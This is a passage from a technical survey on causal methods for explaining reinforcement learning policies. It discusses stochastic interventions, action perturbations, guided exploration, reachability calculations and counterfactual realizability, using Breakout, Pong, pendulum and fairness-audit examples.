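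The arguments for restricting interventions to learnable distributions are not about identification. The probability π(a | s) has the same value whether or not any agent could learn to play well from s. A proof that some effects are identifiable only through concept space therefore does not require learnability, at least under the definition of identifiability used here. Learnability matters when someone uses the result to predict the agent's behaviour in deployment or to judge the agent.

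This suggests choosing q to suit the purpose. To predict behaviour in use, the experimenter should choose a q that resembles the states expected there, including new ones. To find out which feature a policy relies on, the experimenter has to separate that feature from the features that usually occur with it, and should prefer the mildest separation that works because it is the easiest to relate to ordinary play. To judge performance, the experimenter also needs evidence that some agent could have done better.

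### Stochastic interventions

Some methods keep interventions within reach by design. The least demanding comes from statistics and needs no new data. In a stochastic intervention, the researcher sets a variable at random, with probabilities that may depend on the situation. In place of "everyone receives the treatment", Zivich and colleagues consider a plan that gives each type of patient a chosen probability of receiving it. Applied to an agent, with g(c | z) for the probability that the plan sets the concept to c in situation z, the probability of action a becomes

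Σ P(z) · g(c | z) · π(a | c, z)

with the sum over both z and c. Positivity now has to hold only for the values that the plan uses. Where the recordings contain just one value of the concept, the plan can leave that value in place.

Suppose the paddle in Breakout is on the left, in the middle and on the right in a third of recorded frames each, and the ball varies only when the paddle is in the middle.

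| Paddle | Ball on the right, recordings | Ball on the right, plan |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0% | 0% |
| middle | 50% | 80% |
| right | 100% | 100% |

For an agent that always follows the ball, the plan raises the probability of moving right by 0.3 in a third of frames, or 0.1 overall, and the recordings identify this effect. Suppose a second agent follows the ball only when the paddle is in the middle, and otherwise moves toward the side the paddle is already on. It would produce the same recordings, and the plan's effect on it is also 0.1. But moving the ball from left to right in every frame would have an effect of 1 on the first agent and ⅓ on the second. By choosing the plan instead, the researcher has given up the chance to learn which effect is correct.

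The plan thus gives a precise answer about the middle of the screen and none about the sides. If the ball never varied at any paddle position, the plan would give no answer about the middle either. Zivich and colleagues note that researchers can then identify only the "natural course", the average outcome under the recorded distribution, without any intervention.

### Perturbing the agent's actions

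An experimenter who can run the agent but not edit the game can still disturb the agent's actions. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to every action before the agent executes it. If the policy chooses a torque of 1.0, the motor might apply 1.1. The shifts come from a normal distribution and do not depend on the state, so any systematic difference in reward that follows them is their effect.

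An episode contains hundreds of numbers, and Kekić and colleagues want an explanation that people can read. They fit a tiny causal model with only two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y, where Y depends on Z through a straight line plus noise. One learned function computes Z from the states and actions of the whole episode. Another translates the shifts into a change in Z. The model is good if two procedures give nearly the same distribution of Z and Y: shifting the actions in the real system and then summarising the episode, or making the corresponding change to Z in the small model. The training loss is

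loss = E[D(summary of the shifted episodes, prediction of the small model)]

where D measures the difference between two distributions and the average runs over a distribution of shifts, P_I. In this method P_I has the role of q. If no small model fits perfectly, a different P_I can lead to a different best explanation.

A perfect fit removes that dependence. Kekić and colleagues prove that a solution that is exact for every possible shift is unique, apart from the scale and zero point of Z. The proof assumes that noise is additive, that its density satisfies a technical condition and that Z affects Y. It also requires the solution to be exact under shifts of all the variables that feed into Z. In the experiments with agents, these include the states, which the researchers never shift, so the theorem as stated does not guarantee that the explanations of those agents are unique. The method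 did find the exact solution in ten artificial systems built to have one.

The method produced useful findings in two control tasks. In the first, agents had to swing a pendulum upright. One policy earned more when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For another policy, the fitted model indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would raise the reward. Inspecting the episodes showed that this policy let the pendulum tip over the top and then had to bring it round a full turn.

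In the second task, a simulated robot arm returned table tennis balls. Low rewards were associated with swinging forward too early and with balls that travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern.

These findings differ in how well they support causal claims. The torque result concerns something the researchers shifted. The pendulum's starting side was already random, so a simple comparison of average rewards identifies its effect. But nobody set the arm's position during the swing. It depends on earlier actions and the incoming ball, and its appearance in Z does not show what would happen if someone moved the arm and changed nothing else.

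Action shifts identify how a change in what the agent does affects its reward. They can't answer most questions about why the agent chose its action, because each shift comes after the policy has chosen. The states that follow a shift can help a little. In Breakout, for example, a shifted paddle is briefly out of line with the ball, so the agent's next move is evidence about whether it follows the ball or the paddle. In the simplified Pong, shifting the agent's paddle never separates the opponent from the ball, so it can't show which of them the agent follows.

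### Guiding the agent to unfamiliar states

Letting another policy act for a while can produce larger departures from ordinary play. Frost and colleagues run the agent, pause at a random moment and let an exploratory policy act for a fixed number of steps. The original agent then resumes, and people watch videos of what it does. Every state in the videos is reachable because the exploratory policy got there by legal moves.

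Ideally, the states where the agent resumes would have the same distribution as those it will meet in deployment. Since nobody knows that distribution in advance, Frost and colleagues aim for equal coverage of all reachable states, and suggest a narrower distribution for users who know more. They also say which changes their method can cope with:

- A start in a different but reachable place is the case it was designed for.
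- A start in an unreachable place is probably beyond it.
- If a wall disappears but the agent's internal representation hardly changes, the videos should remain informative.
- If the rules of movement change everywhere, they are unlikely to help.
- If the rules change in only a few places, viewers will not foresee the change itself, but they may be able to predict what the agent does afterwards.

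In the third case, the state with the missing wall is unreachable, but reachable states can still be a good guide to how the agent behaves in it. Whether they are depends on the policy, so the only way to be sure is to test the agent on the altered board.

Frost and colleagues tested the videos on online workers, using an agent that had learned to cross a grid of four rooms starting from one of them. In the first task, each participant watched ten videos and then picked the agent's real behaviour in an unfamiliar room from three options. Participants who saw the guided videos were right 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Those who saw random videos of ordinary play were right 4% of the time, and those who saw moments when the agent was most certain of its action were right 15% of the time. One of the wrong options showed an agent that always succeeded, so ordinary videos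 may have persuaded people that the agent would succeed everywhere. Each group had only ten participants. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail, and the three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference.

The study measured what people understood, not whether the effects were identifiable. If the exploratory policy covers every reachable combination of features, positivity holds for those combinations, and an analyst could compare states that differ in a single concept. The researchers could program such a policy by hand because the grid was simple, but in a larger game the policy may miss the combinations that matter. A single handover also usually changes many features at once, so an analyst can identify how the agent behaves from the new state but not which feature is responsible.

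### Computing which interventions are reachable

Sometimes an experimenter can set a few variables directly and has to rely on the environment to change the others. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, show how to work out which states are then within reach. They number all the states and write the current one as a vector z₀ with a single 1 in it. A matrix F marks which states the experimenter can produce from which by setting the permitted variables, and a matrix T marks how the environment then moves. A state is reachable if its entry in

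(TF)ᵏ z₀

is greater than zero for some number of cycles k.

Their example has two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The experimenter can set only x₁, and after every intervention the environment swaps the two values. From (0, 0), the experimenter can leave the state alone or change it to (1, 0). After the swap, the state is (0, 0) or (0, 1). By setting x₁ again, the experimenter can reach any of the four combinations. The experimenter can therefore control x₂ without setting it directly.

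Under this definition, which states are reachable depends on the game and on which variables the experimenter may set. If the experimenter may set only the agent's actions, the reachable states are those that some policy reaches. If the experimenter may set every variable, every combination of values is reachable in one step. Concept space is therefore the extreme case of the same calculation, provided that the combinations are meaningful.

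Zhao and colleagues prove a condition for recovering a complete causal graph, which shows which variables affect which others. For every arrow between two variables, some intervention must set exactly one of them. A researcher can use this condition, together with the reachability calculation, to check whether a planned set of experiments can recover the graph. It does not give the size of any effect, and it specifies which variables to set but not in what circumstances.

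The causal effects an experimenter can find can depend heavily on the circumstances. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. If the experimenter can never reach a state with the door unlocked, pushing will never reveal the arrow from "push" to "open". Zhao and colleagues handle this by allowing a different graph for each kind of circumstance, but acknowledge that they have not analysed how unreachable states affect causal inference.

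The matrices also become too large to use for a real game. Breakout's bricks alone can form 2¹⁰⁸ (about 3 × 10³²) patterns, and every matrix would need a row for each one. Researchers have to reason from the game's rules instead, as in the argument about the missing brick in the top row.

### Which counterfactual distributions can be sampled

Some questions require information about the same case under two different conditions. For example, if an agent moved right and missed the ball, we might ask whether it would have hit the ball by moving left. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, ICLR 2025) shows that data can be collected directly for some of these questions but not others, although many researchers had believed it was impossible for all of them.

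A distribution is realizable if some sequence of physical actions would let an experimenter draw samples from it. Identifiability instead concerns what a researcher can infer from data of another kind. The main constraint on realizability is that each case, such as a patient or a round of a game, can go through each causal mechanism only once. After a patient's body has responded to a drug, nobody can go back and observe its response to a placebo under identical conditions.

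This still allows more interventions than one might expect, because an experimenter can sometimes change what one mechanism receives without changing what the others receive. In one example, auditors suspect that an automated system issues speeding tickets unfairly to cars of certain colours. A car's colour might also affect its speed, through the reactions of other drivers, and even a randomised trial that assigned cars to drivers would not in general separate this effect from colour's direct effect on ticketing. The auditors therefore edit the video, so that a blue car drives at whatever speed a blue car would, but the ticketing system receives footage of a red one.

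The same method works on an agent that plays from images. An experimenter can redraw the ball elsewhere in the image the agent receives without moving the real ball, which the opponent continues to follow. In the simplified Pong, the image then shows the ball and the opponent at different heights, which no policy could have brought about. A realizable experiment can therefore involve an unreachable state. This experiment identifies the effect of the displayed ball's position on the agent's next action, but not how the game would continue if the real ball had moved.

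Raghavan and Bareinboim give a test for whether a distribution is realizable by the best-equipped experimenter, one who can alter each variable separately for every mechanism that uses it. The test is to list every variable that the quantities of interest depend on, along with the conditions under which each quantity requires it. The distribution is realizable if and only if no variable appears in the list under two different conditions.

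Suppose, for example, that a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for a scholarship. If race is visible only through the applicant's name, auditors can send the two models the same CV with different names to sample both decisions together. In simulations, almost half of 1,000 classifiers trained to satisfy ordinary interventional measures of fairness exceeded a 5% limit on the discrimination that the college cared about. Classifiers trained on the directly sampled measure nearly always stayed within the limit. But if a shared first step summarised each CV for both models, that step would have to process one CV under two names, and the test would rule out the experiment.

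One realizable distribution is particularly easy to sample from a software agent. It combines the action the agent was about to take with the result of a different action that the experimenter imposed. The experimenter only has to log the policy's choice before overriding it, as Kekić and colleagues could do with every shift. In the earlier hockey example, the coach could not see that injured players held back from shooting. A coach who asked each close player what they were about to do, and then ordered a shot at random, would find that players who had meant to shoot scored half the time and the others never did. This would identify how much the order helps each group without recording anyone's health.

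The result still requires positivity. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that the experimenter's randomising device can produce every value of the variable, and that the causal graph is known. Their test determines whether two conditions conflict within a single case, but not whether the resulting state would occur in deployment or whether an agent could learn to handle it.

Their central constraint also concerns physical processes, and it need not hold in a simulator. An experimenter who restores the saved state and the random seed can record both whether the agent hit the ball after moving right and whether it would have hit it after moving left. This pair is never realizable under the constraint. The constraint still holds for a physical robot, because nobody can return the arm, the ball and the surrounding air to exactly the same state.
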